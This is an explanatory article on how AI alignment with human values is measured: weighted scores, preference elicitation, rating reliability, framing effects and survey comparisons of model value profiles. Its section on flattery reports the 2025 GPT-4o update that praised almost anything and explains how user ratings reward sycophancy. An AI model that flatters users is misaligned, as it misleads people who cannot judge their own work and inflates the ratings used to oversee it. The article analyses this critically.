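# Estimating how well AI behaviour matches human values, and tracking the estimate over time

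## What does it mean for AI behaviour to match human values?

Value alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence (AI) systems to act in line with what people value. Writers on the subject usually divide it into a normative part, deciding which values a system should follow, and a technical part, building a system that follows them. Once a system exists, someone also has to find out how well the work succeeded. For example, a company with a new language model (a program that produces text, like those behind chatbots) wants to know whether the model behaves better than the one it replaces, and a hospital wants to know whether to let the same model answer patients.

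Both need an alignment estimate, which is a number or graded judgement of how well an AI's behaviour matches stated reference values, together with its uncertainty. The reference values must be those of a named person, group or document, because otherwise there is nothing to compare the behaviour with.

### Values, goals and preferences

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that their writers used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably for what AI should align with. They suggest distinguishing the three. A value is general and abstract, and people use it to form goals and judge possibilities. A goal is what a value leads to in a particular context. A preference is a priority between options or outcomes, based on underlying goals and values, though people can also prioritise among those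 goals and values themselves.

A doctor who values honesty might have the goal that a frightened patient understands his diagnosis, and so prefer a long conversation to a leaflet. Someone who saw only this preference could not easily infer the goal or value behind it, because the doctor might instead like talking or fear a lawsuit. McKinlay and colleagues note the same difficulty with goals, since the values behind a goal need not be obvious to someone who inspects it.

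A score built from preferences therefore needs a further argument to count as a score of values, and that argument is often missing. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% started from principles instead. Yet 90% treated values as measurable, and 91% named no specific group of people whose values the system should follow. One paper that did name a group was a well-known 2022 paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, which states that the model was aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the paper's own labellers and researchers.

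The 82% may overstate the rate of preference talk in the field at large, because Smart and colleagues sampled papers that cite four influential works, and those works did much to establish the practice of training models on human preferences. McKinlay and colleagues searched a general database, but only up to November 2023 and with one person doing the coding. The two reviews make the same complaint about definitions despite having such different samples, which makes the complaint fairly credible.

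McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines, because values and the contexts that give them meaning both change. If they are right, an alignment estimate should include a date.

### Behaviour and motives

While an employer's camera is recording the till, customers cannot tell whether the shopkeeper gives correct change because he is honest or because he is being watched.

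The philosopher Joshua May and co-authors from Google DeepMind and several universities make a similar distinction for AI in a *Nature* paper, described by UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of May's university. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing those outputs on the basis of morally relevant considerations. There is some evidence that a model can have the first without the second. They cite a case where models gave substantially different and sometimes opposite answers to identical questions when researchers asked for a brief open reply instead of a multiple-choice answer. The moral content of the questions had not changed, so something else must have influenced at least one of the answers.

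Their remedy is to vary the details of a scenario. For example, a competent model's verdict on a lie to one's spouse should depend on whether the lie conceals a surprise party, which matters morally, but not on whether it is told on a Monday, which doesn't. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar raise a related worry in *Beyond Verdicts* that current evaluations focus too much on whether a model reaches the accepted verdict and too little on its reasoning.

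An alignment estimate concerns behaviour, which evaluators can observe and the people affected have to live with. But Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that good conduct on a finite set of tests is compatible with many different underlying dispositions. Such tests can therefore bound behaviour within the tested range, but they cannot establish what the system would do outside it. Motives matter there because a model that gave good answers for good reasons would be more likely to behave well in a situation that nobody had thought to test. This is why May and his co-authors regard competence as probably the best evidence for reliable performance at scale.

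### The estimate as an average

The simplest way to write an alignment estimate is as a weighted average:

A = Σ D(x) × m(x), summed over all situations x

Here m(x) is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the behaviour in situation x fits the reference values, and D(x) is the weight given to that situation. The weights add up to 1. If D(x) is the share of real use that situation x makes up, A is the expected fit in a randomly chosen interaction.

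Suppose an assistant acts acceptably in 98% of routine cases and in 70% of rare, hard ones, such as a user who hints at self-harm in the middle of a question about homework. If hard cases carry 1% of the weight,

A = 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.977

and if they carry 30%,

A = 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.896

The assistant is the same in both lines, so the eight-point drop comes entirely from the change in weights. The weights also affect how much an improvement raises A. If the developers raise the score on hard cases from 70% to 80%, A rises by 0.1 points when hard cases have a weight of 1% and by 3 points when they have a weight of 30%.

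Both weightings are reasonable. The 1% figure suits someone who wants to know how the assistant behaves on a typical day, and the 30% figure suits someone who thinks most of the possible harm would come from the hard cases. Readers are misled when they treat a figure computed to serve one purpose as if it served the other.

Any value of A depends on four choices: whose values serve as the reference, which situations count, how to score fit, and how to average the scores. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give a similar list in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* for tests that compare models with human populations. They warn that a weakness in any one choice can spoil a score that looks precise.

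m(x) depends on whose values serve as the reference. A frank answer about assisted dying may fit one person's values and conflict with another's, so m(x) has no definite size until someone chooses the reference. Wu and Bodhwani therefore advise reading a score as alignment to a specified population under specified conditions.

A situation includes more than the user's words. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, imagine two clinical tools built on the same model. When a user asks about a drug interaction, one tool shows the model's first reply, while the other makes the model ask about history, current medications and allergies before it recommends anything. No test of the model alone could distinguish the two tools, so x has to cover the surrounding software and the people who use it. An experiment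 in the same paper, with 180 transcripts and three models, suggests that a standard adjustment would not correct for these surroundings, because instructions meant to make answers easier for users to check raised one model's score to the top of the scale and left another's unchanged.

Even when the test designer knows which situations matter, the test contains only some of them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and found that 12.3% took their items solely from readily accessible data, while another 27.0% did so in part. It gives the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to handle. A good score on that exam would not predict how well a model copes with large numbers. In an alignment test built this way, D(x) depends on which items were convenient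 to include.

Researchers have defined m(x), the score for fit, in surprisingly different ways. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) uses about 115,000 pairs of prompts based on Wikipedia's sections on controversies. The two prompts in each pair frame opposite sides of a public debate. An AI judge, meaning a language model that scores another model's behaviour, rates how far the two replies agree, so a model scores well if it keeps the same stance under both framings. This consistency is worth measuring, but it is very different from fit with any particular person's values, because a model that took the same cruel position in both replies would also score very well.

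Averaging can hide errors that cancel out. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size. In one group 80% of people choose option A, in the other 20% do, and the model reverses the two figures. Over the whole population, both the people and the model choose A half the time, so the match looks perfect even though the model is off by 60 percentage points for each group. Averaging over situations can mislead in the same way, since good conduct in a thousand trivial exchanges can offset bad conduct in a grave one. Someone who rejects that trade-off could report the lowest score across the classes of situation, which for the assistant above is 0.70 under either weighting.

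### An early formal proposal

In *Measuring Value Alignment*, Barez and Torr (2023) made one of the earlier attempts to define such a measure mathematically, building on work by Sierra and colleagues. They score norms, or rules of behaviour, by the changes they lead to in the world. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and transitions by which an action leads from one state to the next. A norm alters the transitions. For instance, under a 20% income tax, receiving a salary leads to a state with less money than it would without the tax.

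For each person and each value, a preference function R gives every step from one state to another a number between −1 and 1. A step that makes things worse by the light of that value gets a negative number. (One passage in the paper has the sign the other way round, but its worked example needs this reading.) The alignment of a norm with a value is then the average of R over the steps in a path, averaged again over all the paths that the norm allows:

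alignment = (1/|P|) Σ over paths p of [ (1/|p|) Σ over steps in p of R(state before, state after) ]

where |P| is the number of paths and |p| the number of steps in path p.

In Barez and Torr's example, a car can be in one of three states: Safe, Unsafe or Accident. Under the norm "always drive slow", the car stays Safe, so the norm scores 0 for safety. Under "drive fast when safe", the car can pass from Safe to Unsafe, which counts as −0.2, and from there to Accident, which counts as −0.4. This norm's score, averaged over what they say are four possible paths, is about −0.22. As expected, driving slowly is better aligned with safety.

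In terms of the formula for A, this treats each path as a situation, gives all paths the same weight, and lets m be the average change in preference. The equal weights are hard to defend, because the example assigns a probability of 0.8 to becoming unsafe when driving fast and 0.6 to an accident after that, but the score uses neither. Barez and Torr adopt equal weights for simplicity and say that probabilities could be added. Scoring only changes in preference is also odd, because a car that never left the Accident state would score 0 too.

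Barez and Torr acknowledge several limits of their measure. They average people and values with equal weight, but accept that another way of combining them could change the result, and they do not say whose values to include. The formalism does not account for how sure people are of their preferences, or for values that change. A world of realistic size has too many paths to list, and they had not tried the measure on any real system.

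### Validity, reliability and sampling error

Once someone has made all four choices and has a number, whether to believe it depends on how it relates to what it is supposed to measure. Researchers distinguish the construct, which is what they want to measure, from the indicator, which is what they record. In a well-known mathematics benchmark, the construct is multi-step reasoning, and the indicator is whether a model's answers to grade-school word problems exactly match the answer key.

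Validity is how far a score supports the interpretation people give it. It is hard to establish for alignment because people often disagree about how to define what is being measured. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2% defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had contested definitions, for targets such as "harmlessness". Two evaluators could run the same test, get the same result, and reasonably disagree about whether it showed that the model was harmless.

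Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when nothing has changed. The review by Smart and colleagues illustrates this, because two of them annotated each paper and they published how often annotators agreed. Annotators agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper treats preferences or principles as the basis of values, 75.1% on whether it defines value, and 51.0% on whether it treats values as static or changing. Their finding on preferences is therefore more reliable than their finding that 53% of papers treat values as static. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.221 for the definition question and 0.133 for the question about change, though kappa also tends to be low when nearly every paper falls into the same category. Smart and colleagues put their overall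 agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen rates in their table average about 70%.

A measurement can be reliable without being valid. For example, a model may get the same score every time it takes a multiple-choice test, yet give the opposite answers in open text.

Sampling error is the difference between the score on the cases tested and the score on all relevant cases. Its usual size, the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a pass rate p measured on n independent cases. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

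Suppose a tester collects 500 ordinary conversations with the assistant from the worked example, and about five turn out to be hard. The standard error on the hard cases alone is then about 20 percentage points. If hard cases carry 1% of the weight, this adds little to the standard error of A, which is about 0.7 points. If they carry 30%, the standard error of A is about 6 points, nearly as large as the difference between the two values of A. If the tester had instead sought out 250 hard conversations and 250 others, the standard error would have fallen to about 1.1 points under the 30% weighting and risen only to 0.9 under the 1% weighting.

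## What can people's stated preferences and ratings show?

The score for fit, m(x), depends on somebody's values, and the most direct way to learn them is to ask. Researchers call this preference elicitation, which means learning what people want by having them choose, rank, rate or explain.

### From choices to scores

A researcher who studies choices picks the situations, decides which options to show, collects people's choices, and fits a statistical model to them. For example, in *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants who should get a kidney when only one is available. They described hypothetical patients by eight features, such as the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children, and past violent crimes. In each session, participants chose one patient from each of 60 pairs. The researchers drew most of the feature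 values at random, which makes it easier to separate each feature's effect from the others.

For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the options are usually two replies. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training models with human feedback, Lambert says people are asked to compare replies mainly because they can often tell which of two is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves.

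The usual model for the last step is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a score s and assumes that

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

With equal scores the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as i's lead grows. Suppose a new model's replies win 64% of 400 comparisons with the old model's replies. Then

s_new − s_old = ln(0.64 / 0.36) ≈ 0.58

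standard error ≈ 1 / √(400 × 0.64 × 0.36) ≈ 0.10

The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.37 to 0.78, or a win rate between 59% and 69%. This interval treats the 400 comparisons as independent. If 20 people made 20 comparisons each, and a few of them just liked long replies, the true uncertainty would be larger. The fit also pools people who may disagree.

Only the difference between the scores is meaningful. Adding 100 to both leaves every probability unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. An evaluator who sets the old model's score at 0 and reports 0.58 for the new one has not shown that either behaves well. Both might give dangerous medical advice, and raters might prefer the new one only because it is more polite. For the same reason, scores from two separate fits are not comparable unless the fits share some options (an anchor set).

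The model also predicts that gaps between scores add up. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A should beat C about 76% of the time. This prediction can fail if people compare A with B on tone but A with C on accuracy. Lambert points out that the classical theorem behind single scores, which von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947, requires preferences to satisfy several axioms, including transitivity (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). He thinks essentially none of these axioms hold for the data that developers use to train language models.

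That seems too sweeping about people in general. *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026) had respondents choose between pairs of publication venues and fitted a ranking to each person's choices. Only 3.3% of the choices went against the person's own ranking, and 55.7% of respondents had no conflicts at all. The researchers checked each ranking against the same choices they had used to fit it, which makes people look more consistent. Still, people can evidently be consistent about things they know well, though kidney patients and chatbot replies are less familiar.

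### Choices and ratings

A rating scores one reply on its own, say from 1 to 5, and can supply some of the information that a comparison lacks. If most people rate both models at 1 out of 5, the evaluator learns that even the model with the 64% win rate gives replies that most people consider poor. But one person may give a 3 to a reply that another would give a 4, and a reply that is slightly better than another often gets the same score. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) describes ratings as potentially cheaper and easier to give than comparisons, but inefficient for ordering items that are close in quality.

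People also seem to agree with each other somewhat more when they compare items than when they rate them. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had panels of five annotators judge the aesthetics of images both ways, then converted the ratings into implied choices to make the two comparable. Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was 0.373 for the real choices and 0.306 for the implied ones, so agreement was low in both cases and the difference was modest. The raw figures exaggerate the difference, because annotators had five possible answers for an image and only three for a pair, which gave them more ways to disagree about the image. All five agreed on 42.4% of pairs but on only 5.7% of single images.

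*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports a more worrying result. Annotators scored replies to prompts both one at a time and side by side in pairs, and in 58% of 500 comparisons the two sets of scores ranked the replies inconsistently. The suggested explanation is that annotators attend to different qualities when they see both replies. If so, an evaluator who changed the format between two versions of a model could easily mistake the effect of the format for a change in the model.

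### Asking for reasons

People's choices and ratings do not reveal their reasons, just as the doctor's preference for a long conversation over a leaflet does not. Two people who agree about one kidney patient for different reasons may disagree about the next.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to collect the reasons themselves. They define a value as a set of criteria that a person attends to when making a choice and that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend wants it to be open and to suit an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects something the person cares about for its own sake.

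The Moral Graph Elicitation procedure starts with an interview. Five hundred Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, each chose one of three divisive questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. The third is about which weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. GPT-4 asked the participant what a chatbot should consider when it replies. If the participant offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 could ask about choices they had made in their own life and what they had paid attention to. GPT-4 then summarised the answers on a "values card", which the participant could edit.

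Next, participants read short stories by GPT-4 about people who moved from acting on one value to acting on another, and voted on whether the person in each story had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm originally for ranking web pages, which gives a value more credit for an arrow from a high-ranking value.

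Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented by the process. According to the abstract, 89% also thought the final graph was fair, but participants answered a narrower question. They saw their own value beside two neighbouring values, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and said whether their own was in a fair position. It is still fairly impressive that so many people accepted being outvoted on subjects like abortion.

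On the abortion question, "Informed Autonomy" was the value that came up most often among people who had faced the decision themselves. As more votes came in, it rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This is only one value on one question, but if the same thing happened generally, the method would give weight to experience without anyone having to pick the experts beforehand.

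Participants endorsed cards from other questions about as often as cards from their own question (38.3% and 38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations, but it could equally mean that the cards are so agreeable that they seem to suit any question.

The votes also have a weakness, because GPT-4 wrote the stories under instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants. Showing some participants a story that runs in the opposite direction would help measure how much. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only Americans and had not yet trained a model on the graph. Even a perfect graph would supply only reference values, so someone would still have to score a model's replies against the cards to estimate its alignment.

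*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) uses dialogue to learn one person's standard at a time. In its main example, a user watches an agent pick apples in a small simulated farm and explains whether it acts respectfully. GPT-4 Turbo then guesses which criteria the user is applying, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and suggests others, such as whether it steals apples. Across two studies with 30 participants in total, people's definitions varied widely, and the system captured them more accurately than the baselines. As with the stories, though, a suggestion may remind people of something they already care about or introduce a concern they didn't have.

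### Perceived alignment

A researcher can ask users whether a system seems to share their values, rather than asking what they value. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, October 2026) presents a questionnaire for this, the Perceived Value Alignment Scale.

The researchers began with 1,429 items from questionnaires in earlier research on people working with AI. They reworded the items to fit any system and removed duplicates and irrelevant items, which left 274. Seven experts rated how relevant each one was, and the researchers kept the 106 with an average rating above the midpoint. Each participant then saw one of six scenarios, such as a household robot or a chat-based travel agent, and rated all 106 items from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". There were 607 participants according to the abstract and 601 according to the main text.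 The researchers discarded responses that looked careless and analysed the remaining 518.

Factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that people answer in similar ways, suggested two factors. Value understanding is whether the system seems to understand what matters to the user, for example by knowing why they prefer an action. Value manifestation is whether its actions reflect this, for example by not leading the user away from what they wanted. The number of factors was partly a judgement call, since one standard criterion suggested six and another suggested eight. An independent sample of 259 people supported the two-factor structure after the researchers dropped two weak items, leaving eight items for understanding and five for manifestation. The overall score is the average of the two factor scores.

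The scale does respond to behaviour. In a further test, some people saw a self-driving car wait carefully before a left turn and others saw one take a risk. Some saw a travel agent plan a trip to London, England, and others saw it confuse the city with London, Ontario. Manifestation scores for the better and worse versions differed by about 0.8 standard deviations for the car and nearly 1 for the travel agent, while understanding scores differed by only 0.24 and 0.45.

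However, all five manifestation items are worded negatively ("I reject…") and all eight understanding items are worded positively. Someone who tends to agree with whatever they read would score high on understanding and low on manifestation, so the split between the factors may partly reflect this wording. The researchers dropped two weak items, one of which was the only positively worded manifestation item. Wording probably isn't the whole explanation, because if it were, the careful car should have raised both scores by similar amounts.

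Hegemann and colleagues say they measure perceived alignment, which can differ from actual alignment in either direction. A passenger may approve of a smooth turn without having seen the cyclist the car nearly hit. A patient may feel let down by a correct diagnosis. People can also feel understood because of how a system talks. An assistant that sympathetically restated a user's concern and then ignored it might score well on the item about whether it "can put itself in my shoes". Hegemann and colleagues warn that a system trained to raise its score may learn to appear understanding, and they recommend combining the scale with behavioural measures that do not depend on the user's impression.

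### Asking the same question twice

An evaluator who asks people once must assume that they would give the same answer again. To test this, Keswani and colleagues repeated six kidney cases twice in every session, shuffling the order of the patients and features so that participants would not recognise them. The 404 people in their analysis completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average they departed from their own more frequent answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often when the features pulled in different directions. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would do so about 34–38% of the time with that many repetitions, so the rate on the hardest cases was more than half the rate expected from chance.

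Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had found much the same in two smaller studies with up to ten sessions. In the second, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on uncontroversial cases and about 87% of the time on controversial ones. Accidental choices explain little of this inconsistency, since participants had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window and went back to change it in under 2% of trials.

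These figures limit how well any model can do. A model that always predicted the answer a person usually gives would match a single fresh answer on the controversial cases only about 87% of the time. A score of 87% could therefore be the best possible on those cases, but it would show a real mismatch on the uncontroversial ones. An evaluator who hasn't repeated any questions can't tell which applies.

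Some people are also much harder to predict than others. When Keswani and colleagues trained models on each person's own choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable than for those with stable answers and rules. A low match with the first group may therefore be due more to their instability than to the model.

Not all of this instability should be treated as noise. Many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case an evaluator should trust the earlier answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and they call for data on people's reasons. Their study covered only days and used laypeople's answers to hypothetical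 cases, so it provides little evidence about lasting changes in values.

### Wording and format

People's answers can also depend on how the question describes the options. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, examine cases where the same outcome is described either as lives saved or as lives lost. *Blame framing and prior knowledge influence moral judgments* cites a meta-analysis that put the average effect of such framing on moral judgements at d = 0.22, or about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual conventions. But if half of all people approved of an action under one wording, and judgements followed a normal distribution, about 59% would approve under the other, and that nine-point difference is more than many developers would hope to gain from a new version of a model.

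The average may be a poor guide to any particular question. In one experiment in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, native Chinese speakers judged moral dilemmas in Chinese or in English. When the dilemma was whether to push someone off a footbridge to save several others, 22.2% approved in English and 9.7% in Chinese. In the classic trolley dilemma, about 57% approved in either language. The experiment had only 152 participants and the footbridge result was barely significant, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors* varied the ground rule a robot was supposed to follow and found no overall effect on how good or bad people judged its behaviour. It is sensible to try two wordings of one's own questions and compare the answers.

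Leaving out a possible answer can distort results more than the wording of a question does. In the Moral Machine, a large online experiment, people decided whom a self-driving car should spare when it must kill someone. The results suggested that people want cars to favour some lives over others, such as the young over the old. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this apparent preference for inequality came from the forced choice. Participants could not say outright that the car should treat everyone equally. Those who thought it should ignore age could only try to ignore age in every answer, which would have removed its effect on the results if there were enough of them. Comparisons of chatbot replies can have the same defect. Lambert describes an 8-point scale, used for early versions of Claude, that had no middle option, so raters who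 thought two replies equally good or equally bad still had to favour one.

### Flattery

The problems described so far arise because people's answers vary. Flattery is worse in one respect, because people can consistently prefer it.

Someone who shows a chatbot a weak business plan may enjoy reading that it is brilliant and rate the reply highly. They asked because they can't judge the plan themselves, so they can't tell that the praise is wrong. In the Bradley-Terry model, this adds a bonus to the flattering reply's score. Suppose an honest reply is better on substance by 0.30, but flattery adds 0.58 for the average rater. The honest reply then scores 0.28 lower and wins only 43% of comparisons. Collecting more ratings would shrink the standard error but not the bias. Training a model on these ratings will teach it to flatter, and if the same kind of rating is then used to estimate alignment,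 the flattery will raise the estimate.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days after users complained that it praised and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, small-scale tests had suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery among its release checks, and it went ahead. The user tests were probably an accurate measure of what people liked at the time, but OpenAI was wrong to take them as evidence that the model was serving people well.

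One way to address this is to have people deliberate before they answer. Blair and colleagues cite research in which prompting people to reflect made doctors' diagnoses and consumers' reports of their own preferences more accurate. This should help when people already know enough to spot what is wrong with a reply but haven't stopped to think. It will help less with the owner of the business plan, who can't learn by reflection alone that the market is too small.

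Another option is to use informed raters, either by recruiting relevant experts or by giving ordinary raters the sources they need to check a claim. But whoever selects the experts or sources gains some influence over the result. Experts also may not want the same things as the people who use the system. For example, an accountant can tell a business owner that his forecast is wrong, but not how much risk he should be willing to take.

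Evaluators can also delay the rating until people have seen how the advice turned out. OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Delay works only where the outcome becomes visible and people can connect it to the reply, and many participants will have dropped out by then. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in the study by Keswani and colleagues, 404 completed at least three sessions and only 132 completed all five, although the study lasted no more than about two weeks and paid $12 an hour. A cheaper design would collect immediate ratings from everyone and pay a small random sample well to rate the same replies again some months later. If ratings of flattering replies fell more than ratings of honest ones, the difference would give a rough estimate of how much flattery had inflated the first ratings.

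## How close are a model's values to those of people in surveys?

Raters can misjudge a reply that charms them. An evaluator can avoid this by asking people and the model the same questions separately, then comparing their answers. This compares their value profiles, meaning the pattern of priorities that a person, population or model shows over a set of questions.

### Drawing and comparing profiles

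Opinion surveys are the most convenient source of questions because the human answers already exist. The World Values Survey has asked people in more than 100 countries about their morals and beliefs since 1981. One question is whether men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. The evaluator puts the question and its answer options into a prompt, sends it to the model many times, and counts how often the model picks each option.

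Moral dilemmas work similarly, except that the model reads about a particular case and judges it. With forced trade-offs, the model chooses between two outcomes at a time, and the evaluator uses these choices to fit a score to each outcome, as the Bradley-Terry model does for people's choices. An evaluator can also classify the values a model expresses in real conversations with users, which requires no test questions.

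Suppose that 20% of a country's people agree that men have more right to a job, 20% neither agree nor disagree, and 60% disagree. A model, asked 100 times, agrees twice, takes the middle option 8 times and disagrees 90 times. The total variation distance between the two is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

d = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i| = ½ (0.18 + 0.12 + 0.30) = 0.30

Here p_i is the share of people who choose option i, and q_i is the share of the model's answers that are option i. A distance of 0 means the shares are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. The model would have to change 30% of its answers to match the country, so one could set m(x), the score for fit, to 1 − 0.30 = 0.70.

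Even if the model's true shares were the same as the country's, 100 answers would give a distance of about 0.05 on average, because chance deviations in either direction add to it. The measure also doesn't account for the order of the options, so a move from "agree" to "disagree" counts the same as a move from the middle option to "disagree".

At a distance of 0.30, the model is closer to the country as a whole than any citizen with a firm opinion, since a citizen who always disagrees is 0.40 away and one who always agrees is 0.80 away. A distance of 0.30 therefore doesn't mean that the model would be an outsider in that country. The distance measures how well the model could stand in for the population, not whether its answers would suit any particular person.

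### Agreement and consistency

*Measuring Human-AI Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (Norhashim and Hahn, 2024) treats variation in a model's answers as a fault, whereas the distance includes it in the model's profile. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, now an old model, on 12,000 crowdsourced stories. Each story has a norm, such as "It's kind to wait for people", an action that follows the norm and another that breaks it. In one, Josh, who drives Penelope to work every day, can keep waiting for her to come out of her house or leave without her. The prompt left out the norm and asked whether action a was more moral than action b, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The researchers sent each prompt 100 times.

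The metric counts a story if the model's answers agreed with the norm at least 95 times out of 100. GPT-3.5's answers agreed every time for 69.1% of the stories and 95 to 99 times for another 12.7%, for a score of 81.8%. For a further 7.3%, its answers usually agreed but fell short of 95, so these stories add nothing to the score. Such a strict rule makes sense for a norm against reckless driving, but less so for one about asking neighbours for help.

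In the prompt template that Norhashim and Hahn print, action a is the one that follows the norm. A model that answered 1 to everything would therefore score 100%, and any general leaning towards "yes" would raise the score. Swapping the two actions in half of the prompts would have revealed such a leaning, but sending an identical prompt 100 times cannot, because the leaning would be there every time.

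Norhashim and Hahn also sorted the norms into broader values to produce a profile. GPT-3.5 scored 89.4% on interpersonal conformity but only 51.8% on hedonism and 55.9% on stimulation, which they suggest could be areas for improvement. That may not follow, because the prompt asked which action was more moral. One norm the model consistently failed to support was "It's good to surprise people for their birthdays", and plenty of people enjoy birthday surprises without thinking it immoral to skip one. Norhashim and Hahn warn that the stories mainly reflect the views of White, educated US residents, so the 81.8% is at best a match with that group's norms.

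### Models on the map of world values

In June 2026 The Economist gave World Values Survey questions to 25 leading models, according to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), an Italian news report. The Economist placed the models on a two-axis map that researchers use to compare countries. One axis runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival", which puts economic and physical security first, to "self-expression", which puts more weight on personal freedom and tolerance.

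All but one of the models scored in the self-expression half. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash scored even further in that direction than Sweden. The exception was Talkie, which was trained only on texts from before 1931, but even it was less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa. Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence*, a Czech report, adds that OpenAI's GPT models scored as more secular than Japan, the most secular country.

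A country's place on the map is an average, and people vary widely around it. A model placed beyond Sweden's average may still agree with millions of Swedes. The map also reduces many answers to two numbers, so two models at the same point could still answer particular questions differently.

Some replies don't fit any answer option. *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, quotes an example from The Economist's article. When asked whether children should be taught that gender identity can differ from biological sex, ChatGPT generally agreed, Grok objected, and Claude gave the arguments on each side without choosing one. Coding Claude's reply as the midpoint would record a moderate opinion that Claude never expressed, but leaving the reply out would limit the profile to questions on which the model gave a definite answer.

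Survey answers can also mix values with beliefs about facts. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values*, a 2026 post by one of the researchers, describes a study of attitudes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Seven models scored between 3.32 and 4.12 out of 5 for positive sentiment, against an average of 2.97 in three human samples. GPT-4 was the most positive. According to the post, OpenAI's mission includes AGI, but the study did not show deliberate manipulation.

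The paper appeared in April 2026, but the prompting began in January 2024, so the figures describe models that are now old. The figures are also weak evidence of a difference in values, because two people who both care about jobs and safety may feel very differently about AGI if one expects it to cure diseases and the other expects it to cause accidents. The researchers' larger proposal is a benchmark called SAIA, which would repeat World Values Survey comparisons continuously and for many countries. It is not yet fully operational.

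### Values in real conversations

Few users ask a chatbot survey questions. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examined the values that Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models expressed in ordinary use. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the replies called for judgement as well as facts. A Claude model labelled the values in each conversation. For example, if a user complained that their job didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

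The analysis produced 3,307 distinct values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Claude supported the user's values in 42.7% of conversations and resisted them in 5.4%. Strong resistance tended to occur when users wanted harmful or unethical content.

Here the weights D(x) come from real use, at least for that week. But the study has no m(x), because it didn't compare Claude with a surveyed population. Its list of users' values can't replace survey data, because the researchers counted a user's value only if the user stated it, but counted Claude's values even when a reply only implied them.

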